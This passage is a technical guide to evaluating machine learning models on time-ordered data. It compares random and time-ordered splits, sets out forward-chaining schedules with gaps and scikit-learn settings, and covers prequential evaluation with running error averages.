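The likely cause is sensor drift. A separate model could estimate the day of a measurement from the raw readings with a median error of two to three days over a 71-day period. Under a random split, a diagnostic model can learn how the sensors behaved in every week. It may also learn which diagnoses were common in which weeks. For example, the tuberculosis patients all came in the last two weeks, at a different clinic.

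These drops might be smaller than those an operator would see in forecasting, because in all four comparisons some training weeks came after the test weeks. Each comparison also uses the method that scored best of ten on the held-out weeks, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be a little too high.

In grid computing, the time-ordered score may be more misleading than the shuffled one. Shafin and Ahmed (2026), in *Leakage-Safe and Scheduler-Aware Machine Learning for Grid Job Runtime Prediction*, predicted how long 347,611 jobs on a French computing grid would run, using only information available at submission. Under random five-fold cross-validation, the best model was a nearest-neighbour method, with an $R^2$ of 0.700. When they trained on the earliest 80% of jobs and tested on the rest, the best model was CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, with an $R^2$ of 0.239. These scores come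 from different models, so they don't show how much either model's score dropped.

A simple baseline makes a cleaner comparison because it uses only jobs submitted before the one it is predicting, so it does not learn from later jobs in either test. It predicts each job's runtime from an average of the same user's earlier runtimes, giving recent ones more weight. Its $R^2$ was 0.638 under a random split and −0.157 under the time-ordered one. The tests differ mainly in how recent the user's history is. It runs almost up to the moment of submission under the random split, but stops at the origin under the time-ordered split and is out of date for much of the test period.

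Which score is closer to deployed error depends on whether the grid updates each user's average as jobs finish. If it does, the random-split score is probably closer, though somewhat optimistic, because the baseline can also use earlier jobs that were still running at the time. The time-ordered score suits a grid that never updates its averages. A single long holdout can be too pessimistic for a system that learns continuously, even though it preserves time order.

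### When the time-ordered error is lower

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *From Leakage to Fidelity*, tested seven models that predict how far something will spread, such as a hashtag on Twitter or citations of a physics paper. Their random split assigns whole cascades (a hashtag or paper with all its reposts or citations) to training or test, and a model observes the start of each cascade and predicts its later growth. Their time-ordered split divides the calendar into equal windows, with the test windows after the training windows, and a model predicts activity in one window from the window before.

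For physics citations, all seven models had larger errors under the time-ordered split. CasFlow, the best model under the random split, dropped to fifth place as its squared error on the log counts rose from 1.06 to 2.66. But on Twitter, six of the seven models had smaller errors under the time-ordered split. Across all four datasets, the error fell in 14 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. Peng and colleagues say the size of the inflation depends on the dataset, but in their results, whether the random split inflates or lowers scores also depends on the dataset.

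They also scored how much each dataset changed between windows, mainly by the turnover of users and cascades. This score doesn't predict the gap, as it was higher for Twitter (0.482) than for citations (0.405). Window length may matter more, though with only four datasets this is little more than a guess. The windows lasted five years for citations, two days for Twitter and at most a day for the other two datasets.

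The two splits also involve somewhat different tasks. With the random split, the model predicts the growth of a cascade it has not trained on, starting from the first events. In the time-ordered split, cascades can be any age, and every cascade in the test set also appears in training. If older cascades are easier to predict, that alone could lower the error in the time-ordered split.

### What the difference between two scores contains

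Switching from a random to a time-ordered split usually changes both the training data and the test cases. Let $E(S, U)$ be the average loss on test cases $U$ of a model trained on $S$, with no case in both sets. Write "mixed" for cases drawn from the whole record, "past" for those before the origin and "later" for those after it. The gap then splits into two parts:

$$\begin{aligned} E(\text{past}, \text{later}) - E(\text{mixed}, \text{mixed}) = {} & \big[E(\text{past}, \text{later}) - E(\text{mixed}, \text{later})\big] \\ & + \big[E(\text{mixed}, \text{later}) - E(\text{mixed}, \text{mixed})\big] \end{aligned}$$

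The first bracket is the model's gain from training on cases from the test period as well as earlier ones. The second is how much harder the later cases are for the same model. Most published comparisons report only the total, so a large gap could reflect leakage, a difficult test period or both.

Shafin and Ahmed's simplest baseline predicts the median runtime of the training jobs for every test job, so leakage can barely improve its score. Its mean absolute error was still 25% higher under the time-ordered split (31,031 seconds) than under the random one (24,828 seconds), so the later jobs were apparently harder to predict even without the effect of leakage.

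Differences in class shares between test sets can hide or create a gap between shuffled and time-ordered scores. Liu also reported log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the actual outcome. For logistic regression it was 0.399 under the random split and 0.373 on 28 October, so the time-ordered score looks better. But users clicked on only 15.2% of impressions that day, compared with 18.1% on 26 October, and rarer clicks make a low log loss easier to reach. Predicting each day's click rate for every impression would give a log loss of 0.427 on 28 October and 0.472 on 26 October. The model's loss on 28 October is about 0.875 times this benchmark, practically the same ratio as under the random split, so the apparent advantage disappears.

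Training size also complicates the comparison. Liu's random-split models trained on 4.0 million impressions, while the time-ordered models trained on 3.3 million at the first origin and 3.9 million at the second. At the second origin, where the sizes nearly matched, the AUC gap on the nearest day vanished, so the extra data may explain part of the gap at the first origin. It can't explain all of the differences, because the random split's AUC was still 0.009 to 0.019 higher on the two days furthest from the second origin.

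An operator can separate these effects by scoring both models on the same later cases. With Liu's data, the operator could hold out a random half of the impressions from 26 October, then train one model on the preceding days and another on the same number of impressions from all ten days, excluding those held out. Any difference between their scores would come from the choice of training data. Liu notes that a comparison on the same target day would isolate the effect of the split, but did not run one.

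Even a well-matched comparison samples the future only once if it uses a single later period. A larger test set measures that period more precisely, but it doesn't show how the next one will differ and can make the result look more certain than it is. In another part of the study, Liu adjusted the models' probabilities using recent data, then resampled the test impressions to test whether the change in calibration error was significant. Of 48 changes, 43 were significant, but 20 of those were no larger than the variation between training seeds. Variation between seeds reflects only the randomness of training. To learn how much the gap varies over time, the operator needs several origins, preferably far enough apart that their test periods don't overlap.

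### What predicts a large gap

Copied or overlapping cases are the clearest warning sign, and an operator can often find them without training a model. Asif and colleagues could have found their ninefold copying by counting distinct combinations of crop and year. For windows cut from a longer recording, an operator can calculate the overlap from the window length and the step between windows.

Shuffled and time-ordered scores are also likely to differ widely if the inputs reveal when or where a case arose and the label depends on that. Poddiakov and colleagues trained a model to predict the date from the inputs, which is a useful check, but a positive result does not prove that the main model relies on the date. When recent history is informative, as it was for users' jobs on the grid, the age of the training data also matters, so the gap between the scores depends as much on the update schedule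 as on the data.

Shuffled and time-ordered scores tend to differ little when the rows are distinct and most of the variation comes from stable differences between units that are already in the training data. Asif and colleagues also studied wheat yields in 36 districts of Punjab over 13 seasons, using 464 observations with no copied rows. Differences between districts accounted for 85% of the variance and differences between seasons for 7%. A random forest's error was 0.334 tonnes per hectare under random folds, 0.340 with whole seasons held out and 0.334 under forward chaining. For boosted trees, the figures were 0.240, 0.258 and 0.264. The result applies only to new seasons in the same districts.

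A reversed gap is harder to anticipate because it can arise from an easier test period, and nobody knows whether the next period will be easy. For the same reason, an operator can't correct a random-split score by subtracting a typical gap. On Liu's data, subtracting 0.014 from the AUC would have been about right for the models tested on 26 October but wrong for those that started a day later.

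## Setting up forward-chaining validation

In forward chaining, each fold should copy the deployment as closely as possible. Hornung and colleagues give the general rule: the test data should resemble the cases to come, and the training data should resemble the data behind the final model. In order, the steps are:

1. Date every input and label by when it became available, and sort the cases accordingly.
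2. Choose the origins.
3. Train on a growing or a sliding window, whichever the deployed model will use.
4. Make each test block as long as the retraining interval.
5. Leave a gap that matches the label delay, and allow for any overlap between cases.
6. Fit the preprocessing and tune the model inside each training block.
7. Refit the chosen model on the latest data and deploy it.

### Dates and origins

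Information about an event often becomes available only after the event. Suppose an accident happens in January, the customer files a claim in March and the insurer settles it in June. A model that screens incoming claims makes its prediction in March and can't learn from the outcome before June. If the operator sorts claims by accident date, a model evaluated as if it launched in April will train on an outcome that wasn't known until June.

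Inputs need the same care, because databases often overwrite old values. A corrected sales figure or a customer's current address may not have existed when the model had to predict. When validation uses such values, the model's error usually jumps on the first day of live use, too early for drift to be the cause. To check for this, the operator can save one day's live inputs and compare them a month later with the database's values for that day.

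Cerqueira and colleagues cite the forecasting researcher Leonard Tashman's advice to use several test periods. They describe choosing these periods by phase of the business cycle or at random, as alternatives to spacing them evenly. Even spacing is the natural choice for copying a retraining schedule. Random selection can produce many more scores, but the test periods may overlap, and scores from overlapping periods add less information than scores from separate ones.

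The first origin should come late enough that someone would have launched a model trained on the data available then. If it comes too early, the first scores are poor for reasons unrelated to drift. In Hornung and colleagues' simulation, forward chaining gave notably pessimistic estimates when the data drifted little or not at all, because the early models had so few cases to learn from. Fold errors that fall steeply and then level off are a sign that the early models had too little data.

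### Why the folds must copy the deployed window

A growing window suits a system that retrains on its full history, and a sliding window suits one that discards old cases. Using one in validation and the other in deployment can produce a badly wrong estimate, as in the drifting-mean example, where the average label rises by 0.02 per period and the model predicts its training mean.

Cut the record into ten blocks of ten periods. With a growing window, the first fold trains on block 1 and tests on block 2, and the ninth trains on blocks 1 to 9 and tests on block 10. The training mean equals the level at the middle of the training window, so it lags behind the middle of the test block by half of each. With a window of $w$ periods and a test block of $m$ periods, the expected squared error is

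$$1 + 0.02^2\left(\frac{w+m}{2}\right)^2 + 0.02^2 \times \frac{m^2-1}{12}$$

The last term is the variance of the trend within the test block, about 0.003 for ten periods. The errors of the nine growing-window folds are, in order, 1.04, 1.09, 1.16, 1.25, 1.36, 1.49, 1.64, 1.81 and 2.00. With a sliding window of ten periods, the lag is the same in every fold.

| Training window, in validation and deployment | Average of nine folds | Last fold | Deployed error, periods 101–110 |
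|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 1.43 | 2.00 | 2.21 |
| Sliding, 10 periods | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

The growing-window average error is far too low because most of its folds test models trained on a much shorter history than the deployed model, which gives them a much smaller lag. The last fold comes closest, but it trains on 90 periods instead of 100. The sliding-window errors match the deployed error because the models in those folds have the same lag as the deployed model.

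An operator who validates with the sliding window but then refits on the full record, to avoid wasting data, will report an error of 1.04 and get 2.21. The opposite mismatch, validating with a growing window and deploying a model fitted on a sliding one, is less dangerous but can lead the operator to reject a good model. The growing-window average would be 1.43 for a system that would achieve 1.04.

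Forward chaining at least reveals the problem, because the growing-window errors climb from fold to fold, whereas shuffled folds would all score close to 1.33. Errors can also climb because later periods are harder for any model to predict. To check for this, the operator can score a sliding-window model on the same test blocks. If its error stays flat, the old training data are causing the climb.

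Hornung and colleagues found the same pattern with linear models and random forests. In most settings of their ten-season simulation, the average over growing-window folds underestimated the error after the eighth season, when the record ended. A single fold, trained on seven seasons and tested on the eighth, gave a mostly unbiased estimate of the error immediately afterwards, though the estimate was noisy when data were scarce. They recommend using this last fold instead of the average.

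I think that advice is right for a model that trains on all available data, but it isn't a reason to avoid averaging sliding-window folds when the deployed model also uses a sliding window. Even then, a matching window removes only the error caused by stale training data. The noise variance in their simulation also changed over time, and no choice of window can correct for that.

The best window length depends on how much data there is as well as how fast it drifts. In the drifting-mean example with ten-period test blocks, the best window is about 14 periods when each period has one row, because a shorter window estimates the mean too poorly. With 100 rows per period, the best window is about two periods. Forward chaining can compare candidate lengths like any other setting, provided that the deployed model then uses the best-scoring length. Recurring patterns and rare classes are reasons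 to include longer windows among the candidates.

### Test blocks and gaps

The test block should be as long as the retraining interval so that it covers the same range of model ages as live use. In the drifting-mean example, the error of a model with a ten-period window rises from 1.01 on the next period alone to 1.44 over the next 50. Someone who tests on one period but retrains every 50 would therefore underestimate the error in live use. To see how much the length matters, the operator can sort the test losses by time since launch. If they don't rise within the block, a somewhat longer block does little harm and gives a steadier score.

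Late labels add to the lag. If they arrive five periods after the prediction, the deployed error of the sliding-window model rises from 1.04 to 1.09, but folds without a gap still give 1.04. The easiest check is to note how old the newest labelled case is when the live system retrains, and compare that with the age of the newest labelled case in each fold.

Labels that take time to form have the same effect. If the label is whether a customer cancels within 30 days, and the billing system needs another five days to record it, the gap should be 35 days. The gap also removes the overlap that purged cross-validation deals with, since forward chaining never trains on cases from after the test block.

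Overlapping inputs or smoothed labels are harder to judge. Buczyński, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning vs. Statistical Models for Multi-Horizon Price Forecasting of Second-Hand Electronics*, smoothed daily prices with a 30-day trailing average. All their models had errors near 0.72% when forecasting one to seven days ahead, and a naive baseline remained competitive. Smoothing probably accounts for part of this, because 29 of the 30 daily prices in tomorrow's average are already known today.

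If the business uses the smoothed price, the same overlap will exist when the model is in use, so the test should include it. If the business has to sell at the actual price, the overlap makes the score misleading, and the forecasts should be scored against unsmoothed prices. A 30-day gap would also remove the overlap, but it would test a longer horizon than the business may need.

Cerqueira and colleagues describe the gap as a way to make training and test data more independent. This aim can conflict with reproducing deployment conditions. scikit-learn's official example *Lagged features for time series forecasting* predicts the next hour's value from recent ones and leaves a 48-hour gap between training and test data. If a live system received its labels immediately and retrained every hour, it would train on more recent data than the evaluation does, so the estimate might be slightly pessimistic.

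To estimate error further ahead, Hornung and colleagues trained on the first six seasons, skipped the seventh and tested on the eighth. In many settings this gave a realistic estimate for the second season after the record ended, and in some the estimate was slightly optimistic. They advise against estimating error much further ahead, because the distribution may change unpredictably.

### Preprocessing, tuning and refitting

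Everything the system learns from data, including scaling constants, replacement values for missing inputs, the choice of features and the limits for discarding outliers, should be learned from the training block alone. In the random-walk example, where the level of the label moves by an unpredictable step each period, suppose the operator subtracts each period's average label before splitting the data. Every fold then has an error of about 1.0, because the subtraction removes the unknown level, but the real error four periods ahead is still 2. An operator can check for such a leak by moving the preprocessing inside the folds and seeing whether the scores change.

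Tuning requires its own time-ordered split within each training block, with the same gap as the outer split and, if there are enough data, a test period of the same length. After choosing the settings, the operator retrains the model on the whole training block before scoring it on the outer test block. The resulting score estimates the error of the full procedure, including tuning.

The last step is to refit on the newest labelled data, using the same window rule and tuning routine as in the folds. No fold has tested this exact model. Baranovski points out that each fold has to reserve some periods for testing, so its training window is never the deployed one. Deploying the last fold's model would avoid this problem but would leave out the most recent data.

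### A 24-month schedule

Suppose the record runs from 1 January 2024 to 31 December 2025. The operator retrains the model every three months, and each label arrives one month after its case. A model that goes live on 1 January 2025 can therefore train on cases up to 30 November 2024. Each period in the table runs from the first day of its first month to the last day of its last month.

| Fold | Training, growing window | Training, 11-month sliding window | Gap | Test |
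|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jan–Nov 2024 | Jan–Nov 2024 | Dec 2024 | Jan–Mar 2025 |
| 2 | Jan 2024–Feb 2025 | Apr 2024–Feb 2025 | Mar 2025 | Apr–Jun 2025 |
| 3 | Jan 2024–May 2025 | Jul 2024–May 2025 | Jun 2025 | Jul–Sep 2025 |
| 4 | Jan 2024–Aug 2025 | Oct 2024–Aug 2025 | Sep 2025 | Oct–Dec 2025 |
| Deployment | Jan 2024–Dec 2025 | Feb–Dec 2025 | Jan 2026 | In service Feb–Apr 2026 |

In every row, the model makes predictions for cases from one to four months after its training data end. The deployed model goes live on 1 February 2026 because the last labels for December arrive at the end of January. If the operator launched the fold 4 model that day instead, its training data would have ended five months earlier.

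The sliding window is 11 months long because only 11 months of labelled data exist before the first launch. With a 12-month window, the operator would have to drop fold 1 or train it on one month less than the other folds. A fifth fold could test on October to December 2024, but it would train on only eight months of data, a third of what the deployed growing-window model uses.

To tune the model in fold 1, the operator trains each candidate on January to July 2024, skips August and compares the candidates on September to November. The operator then retrains the best candidate on January to November and evaluates it on the test block. For the deployed model, the operator trains the candidates on January 2024 to August 2025 and compares them on October to December 2025. The reported estimate comes from the four test blocks rather than from the best score in that last comparison, because the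 model tested on each block was tuned only on earlier data.

If some quarters have more cases than others, averaging over all test cases matches the definition of deployed error better than averaging the four fold scores. The fold scores are still worth keeping because only they show how much the error varies from quarter to quarter. They can't separate seasonal effects from drift, because each season appears only once.

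### The schedule in scikit-learn

The Python library scikit-learn provides forward chaining through its *TimeSeriesSplit* class. According to the class's documentation, the default is five splits with a growing training window, no gap between training and test data, and test blocks of $\lfloor n/6 \rfloor$ rows, where $n$ is the number of rows. For a table with one row per month from January 2024 to December 2025, each test block covers four months. The first fold trains on January to April 2024 and tests on May to August 2024, and the last trains on January 2024 to August 2025 and tests on September to December 2025.

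These defaults don't fit the schedule. The test blocks are a month too long, and each fold trains on a final month whose labels would not have arrived by launch. The first model also has only four months of training data. The right settings are `n_splits=4`, `test_size=3` and `gap=1`, with `max_train_size=11` added for the sliding window. The class places the test blocks at the end of the record and removes the gap from the end of each training set.

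It counts rows, not days. The documentation requires equally spaced samples so that all test blocks cover the same length of time. On a table with one row per payment, `test_size=3` would test on three payments. The operator can get round this by splitting the months and then collecting each month's rows:

```python
import numpy as np
from sklearn.model_selection import TimeSeriesSplit

# df["month"] runs from 0 (January 2024) to 23 (December 2025)
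splitter = TimeSeriesSplit(n_splits=4, test_size=3, gap=1)
for train_months, test_months in splitter.split(np.arange(24)):
    train = df[df["month"].isin(train_months)]
    test = df[df["month"].isin(test_months)]
```

Business Science's *TimeSeriesCVSplitter* is another option, which works with dates directly. It takes the training length, forecast horizon and gap in units such as days or months, and is compatible with scikit-learn. It uses a sliding window (named "rolling") by default, so the two tools produce different training sets unless the user sets the window explicitly.

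The settings above are current. Neither scikit-learn's June release notes, *Version 1.9* (2026), nor its notes for the version in development in November, *Version 1.10* (2026), list a change to the class.

### Reading the error of a frozen model by its age

A model that stays in service for years without retraining needs several test blocks for each training date. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) arrange the resulting scores in a table they call a temporal drift matrix. The cell in row $i$ and column $j$ holds the score of a model trained on data from all periods up to and including $i$ and tested on period $j$. They set aside 30% of each period's cases at random and never train on them. For periods up to $i$, they test only on those cases, and for later periods they test on every case.

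Each row shows how one frozen model's error changes as it ages. Each column compares models with different training dates on the same period, which shows how much retraining would have helped. Averaging the cells with the same $j - i$ gives the mean error at that model age.

In the drifting-mean example, a model trained on the latest ten-period block has an error of 1.04 on the next block, then 1.16, 1.36, 1.64 and 2.00 on the following four. These errors average 1.44, which equals the model's deployed error over 50 periods. Forward chaining with one test block per origin would have given only the 1.04.

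The averages are less reliable for older models because they include fewer cells. Ten blocks provide nine cells for models one block old, five for models five blocks old and only one for a model nine blocks old. That last cell compares the earliest training block with the latest test block, so a bad score could come from the model's age or from a difficult final period. Comparing models within one column removes differences between test periods because every model is tested on the same cases, but with a growing window the older models have also trained on less data.

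Holzinger and Colletti summarise each table by its "decay": the average score on the diagonal, where $i = j$, minus the average over all later periods, with the sign reversed for errors. The models on the diagonal have trained on 70% of the cases from the test period, much as in a shuffled split, so their scores are not forecasts. The decay therefore includes both the change from interpolating to forecasting and the effect of ageing. An operator who wants only the effect of ageing can measure the decline from the first period after training.

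Holzinger and Colletti trained models on 37,921 American high-school portraits from 1905 to 2013 to predict each student's recorded sex. A medium-sized convolutional network, which looks for local patterns in an image, was 92.8% accurate when tested on the same period it was trained on, and lost 13.9 percentage points on later years. A small network not designed to look for local patterns started at 69.3% and lost 7.1 points. They conclude that the models that fit their own period best degrade fastest.

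The convolutional network can still be the better choice, even though it is less stable. It averaged about 79% on later years, against about 62% for the more stable network. Its advantage disappeared only on the most distant years, where all the models approached chance. These averages include gaps of many decades, and nobody would leave a model in service that long. For an operator who retrains every few years, only the cells near the diagonal matter, and there the convolutional networks were well ahead.

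The results on Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023 are similar. Models predicted the star rating from the text and were scored by a squared error that gives rare ratings more weight. Recurrent networks, which read a review word by word, had the lowest error on the diagonal (0.680 for the best). Their error rose by up to 0.128 on later reviews, reaching about 0.824. The most stable model was DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained language model with its weights frozen, whose error rose by only 0.043. But every frozen model had an error of at least 0.806 on the diagonal, so their errors on later reviews were at least 0.849. When recurrent networks were trained only on the earliest reviews, their error rose by 0.242, partly because there were more later years to test them on.

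Stability also depended on the task. On scientific abstracts from 2000 to 2025, most models lost only 2.7 to 3.4 points of AUC when classifying papers by subject, while DeBERTa-v3 lost 6.5. I would therefore choose a model by its scores in the column for a recent test period, at the ages it will reach in service, rather than by its reputation for stability.

### Training cost and scarce periods

Time order by itself adds little computation. The four growing-window folds in the 24-month schedule train on 11, 14, 17 and 20 months of data, 62 in total, while four-fold shuffled cross-validation trains on 18 months each time, 72 in total. Tuning inside every fold and retraining frequently require much more computation. With 30 candidate settings, each of the four folds and the final refit need 31 training runs, for a total of 155. A full table by training and test period can require many more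 runs if it has many rows. Holzinger and Colletti compared 21 image models with five random seeds each, which means 105 training runs for every training date.

A system that retrains daily would need 365 folds to cover a year. One shortcut is to retrain less often in validation than in use, as Hornung and colleagues did when they retrained once per season to save computing time. They note that this also resembles practice in official statistics, where models often run for long periods without an update. But for a system that retrains daily, this shortcut tests models that are older than the ones it would actually use. A better shortcut is to keep the one-day test blocks but use only, say, 30 of them, spread across the year.

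More computing does not increase the number of past periods. Suppose the four quarterly error rates are 10%, 12%, 11% and 15%. Their mean is 12%, but a 95% confidence interval based on four values runs from about 8.6% to 15.4%. More cases per quarter would hardly narrow it. The interval is also valid only if the quarters are independent and share one average, which is doubtful under drift.

When folds overlap, their number can overstate how many separate test periods the data contain. In Baranovski's sliding-window scheme, the window moves forward one period at a time. With ten periods, a training window of three and a test block of two, this gives six folds but at most three non-overlapping test blocks. Long forecast horizons leave the fewest separate test periods. Buczyński and colleagues forecast prices up to 365 days ahead from a record that runs from January 2022 to March 2025. After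 a first year of training data, that leaves only two separate year-long test periods. The study covers more than 100 phone and laptop models, but these don't add test periods because they all span the same two years.

This shortage may lead an operator to use the latest period for everything, since it is the most like the future, but the score used to choose a model tends to overstate how good that model is. If an operator compares 20 equally good models on the last quarter, and the noise in each score is independent with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the winner will look about 0.9 points better than it is, on average. The real effect is usually smaller, because the scores of models tested on the same cases tend to err in the same direction. In Baranovski's bound on the resulting error, the part that depends on the number of candidates grows only with the square root of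 the logarithm of that number. At 95% confidence, going from one candidate to 100 increases that part by about 46%. But the bound assumes that every case is independent, so it doesn't account for a quarter that happened to favour one type of model.

Tuning inside the training blocks prevents this as long as the operator runs the whole procedure once. If the operator sees a disappointing score for October to December 2025 and keeps trying other types of model until the score improves, that quarter has become tuning data. The operator can either keep the quarter out of all comparisons until the end, which means choosing the model using older periods, or treat the score as provisional until the labels for February to April 2026 have arrived.

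## Setting up prequential (test-then-train) evaluation

A system that learns from every labelled case in effect has a new origin at each one, so forward chaining would need one fold per case to reproduce its updates. Prequential evaluation needs only one pass through the data.

### The loop

1. Train an initial model on a warm-up stretch at the start of the record, without scoring it.
2. Take the next case in order of arrival and predict its label.
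3. Compare the prediction with the true label and record the loss.
4. Update the running error estimate.
5. Train the model on the case and return to step 2.

The usual assumption is that each label arrives before the inputs of the next case (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026, *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*). If labels come late, steps 3 to 5 have to wait for them, which changes both the model and the estimate.

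Training in step 5 can mean a small update or a complete refit. *Beating the Holdout* (Blum, Kalai and Langford, 1999) describes progressive validation, an early version of test-then-train evaluation that adds each tested example to the training set and reruns the learning algorithm. Refitting after every example would take far too long for most streams, so evaluators usually choose a model that can learn from one example at a time.

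The model must predict each example before training on it. A nearest-neighbour model that trained first would match each test case to its own stored copy and never make a mistake. Anything else that learns from labels, such as a table of average fraud rates per shop, must also be updated only after the prediction. The order matters less for scaling constants that depend only on the inputs, since a live system also has the inputs before it predicts.

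Many systems receive cases in chunks, such as one file per hour. The model predicts every case in a chunk and trains on the chunk only after the operator has scored all the predictions. Scaling a chunk by its own mean is fine if the live system will also have the whole chunk before predicting, but it leaks later inputs if live cases arrive one at a time.

Chunk size can change the result a lot. In the random-walk example, the level of the label shifts at random each period. If 100 rows arrive one after another in each period, a model that updates after every row soon learns the new level, and its expected squared error is about 1.03. The error is 1.25 if the model updates once per period, and averages 1.63 if it updates every four periods. Each figure is correct only for a live system that updates at the same rate.

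An alternative is to pause at intervals and test the model on a separate, recent holdout set. Haug, Tramountani and Kasneci (2022), in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, point out that this gives only snapshots and can miss short-lived changes. They recommend it only when both the data and the model are known to be stable. The holdout set also uses up recent labelled cases the model could have learnt from.

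### Three running averages

Let $e_i$ be the loss on case $i$, counted from the end of the warm-up. The whole-history error is the plain average of all losses so far, and the operator can update it without storing them:

$$P_i = P_{i-1} + \frac{e_i - P_{i-1}}{i}$$

The sliding-window error averages only the last $w$ losses. Once the window is full, each new loss replaces the oldest one:

$$P^{(w)}_i = P^{(w)}_{i-1} + \frac{e_i - e_{i-w}}{w}$$

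The fading-factor error multiplies the weight of every past loss by a number $a$ just below 1 at each step. It needs two running totals, one for the weighted losses and one for the weights, both starting at zero:

$$S_i = e_i + a\,S_{i-1}, \qquad N_i = 1 + a\,N_{i-1}, \qquad P^{(a)}_i = \frac{S_i}{N_i}$$

The next table shows all three over ten cases, with a window of 4 and a fading factor of 0.8. Both values are much too small for real use, but they make the arithmetic easy to check.

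| Case | Loss | Whole history | Window of 4 | $S_i$ | $N_i$ | Fading factor 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 2.44 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 2.95 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 3.36 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 3.69 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 1.26 | 3.95 | 0.32 |
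| 8 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 2.01 | 4.16 | 0.48 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 2.61 | 4.33 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 2.09 | 4.46 | 0.47 |

After ten cases, the estimated error is 0.40 over all cases, 0.75 over the window and about 0.47 with the fading factor. The correct prediction on case 10 lowers the fading-factor error at once, but the window's error stays at 0.75 because case 6, which drops out of the window, also had a loss of 0. The window's error can also fall when the model has not changed, because an old burst of errors has left the window.

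Some implementations skip $N_i$ and use $P_i = a\,P_{i-1} + (1-a)\,e_i$, starting from zero. The resulting estimate is fine after a long run but far too low at the beginning. With a fading factor of 0.999, the weights add up to only 0.39 after 500 cases, so a steady error rate of 20% would appear as about 8%.

These formulas work for any measure that is an average of per-example losses. Recall and precision are ratios, so the operator has to apply the fading factor or window to the counts of correct and incorrect predictions, and then divide. AUC depends on how cases rank against each other, so calculating it requires a window of stored scores.

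### What the average estimates

Let $R_t$ be the expected loss on case $t$, given everything that happened before it, including the training of the model that predicts it. That model is already fixed when the case arrives, so the difference $e_t - R_t$ has mean zero given the past. A running total of such differences is a martingale, meaning that its expected next step is always zero, whatever has happened so far. For losses between 0 and 1, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far the total can stray:

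$$\Pr\left(\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} R_t\right| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 gives $n = \ln 40 / (2 \times 0.01^2)$, or about 18,444. After that many cases, with 95% probability, the average loss is within one percentage point of the average risk of the successive models.

This argument holds even if the distribution changes. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, apply it to the difference between two forecasters' scores, and it applies directly to one model's losses too. In their setting, an adversary could choose each outcome's distribution after seeing the forecasts. Gama and colleagues (2013) give the same figure of 18,444 but derive it for randomly drawn examples, a condition the martingale version does not need.

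The constant depends on how carefully one applies the inequality. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), a textbook, gives a short proof for independent cases from a fixed distribution. That proof uses only the fact that each difference is at most 1 in size, so the same precision would take about 73,800 cases. The smaller number comes from also using the fact that the loss itself spans a range of only 1. A loss that ranges from 0 to $M$ needs $M^2$ times as many cases, and an unbounded loss such as squared error has no guarantee of this kind unless the operator caps it.

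The average risk in the formula measures the past performance of a sequence of models, each scored on the cases it predicted. It is therefore close to the error the system would have had if deployed over that period. It doesn't measure error in the next period, when the distribution may change again, or the error of the final model, which has not yet made any predictions.

Gama and colleagues' theorems on convergence to the lowest achievable error are stronger than this, but they apply only to independent cases from a stationary distribution. In the versions with forgetting, the error over a fixed-length window settles near the limit but keeps fluctuating around it, because the noise never shrinks. The proof therefore lets the window be as large as necessary, and the theorem for fading factors covers only approximate convergence. With a true error rate of 10% and a fading factor of 0.999,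 the estimate would keep varying with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, however long the stream ran.

Two common habits break the martingale guarantee. One is tuning on the stream itself and reporting the best score, which overstates the model's performance, as it also does in forward chaining. Choosing the settings on the warm-up stretch avoids this. Otherwise the bound has to hold for all the scores at once, which for 20 configurations raises the number of cases needed from 18,444 to about 33,400.

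Watching the score and stopping when it looks good also invalidates the interval, because the 95% applies to a single sample size chosen in advance. Choe and Ramdas construct confidence sequences, whose intervals all hold at the same time with 95% probability, so the operator can check the score as often as they like. These intervals can be only slightly wider. The normal mixture, a standard construction, has a half-width of about 1.1 percentage points instead of 1 at 18,444 cases when tuned to be tight around that number.

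### Early errors and later drift

The model's early mistakes make the whole-history error pessimistic on a stationary stream. Drift can reverse this, because old successes then hide new failures.

Suppose a model's error rate is 40% on its first 1,000 cases and 10% after that. At case 100,000 the concept changes abruptly, and the error rate rises to 30% and stays there. The table gives the expected values of two estimates.

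| After case | Whole history | Window of 1,000 | Current error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13.0% | 10% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 10.3% | 10% | 10% |
| 110,000 | 12.1% | 30% | 30% |

The whole-history figure is 3 points above the current model's risk after 10,000 cases and 18 points below it after 110,000. It is still an accurate average of the past risks at both times, so the martingale bound holds. Leaving the first 1,000 cases out of the score would have closed the early gap but barely changed the later one.

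Gama and colleagues prove that the error averaged over the whole history is never below the error averaged over a recent window, but the proof assumes that the average error falls as the model learns. The result no longer holds once drift makes the model worse. If drift makes the task easier, the whole-history average overestimates the model's current error by even more.

The whole-history average is still useful for measuring past performance. For example, an operator who wants to know how many frauds the system would have missed last year should weight every case from that year equally. A short memory is for tracking the model's current performance.

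### Choosing a window or a fading factor

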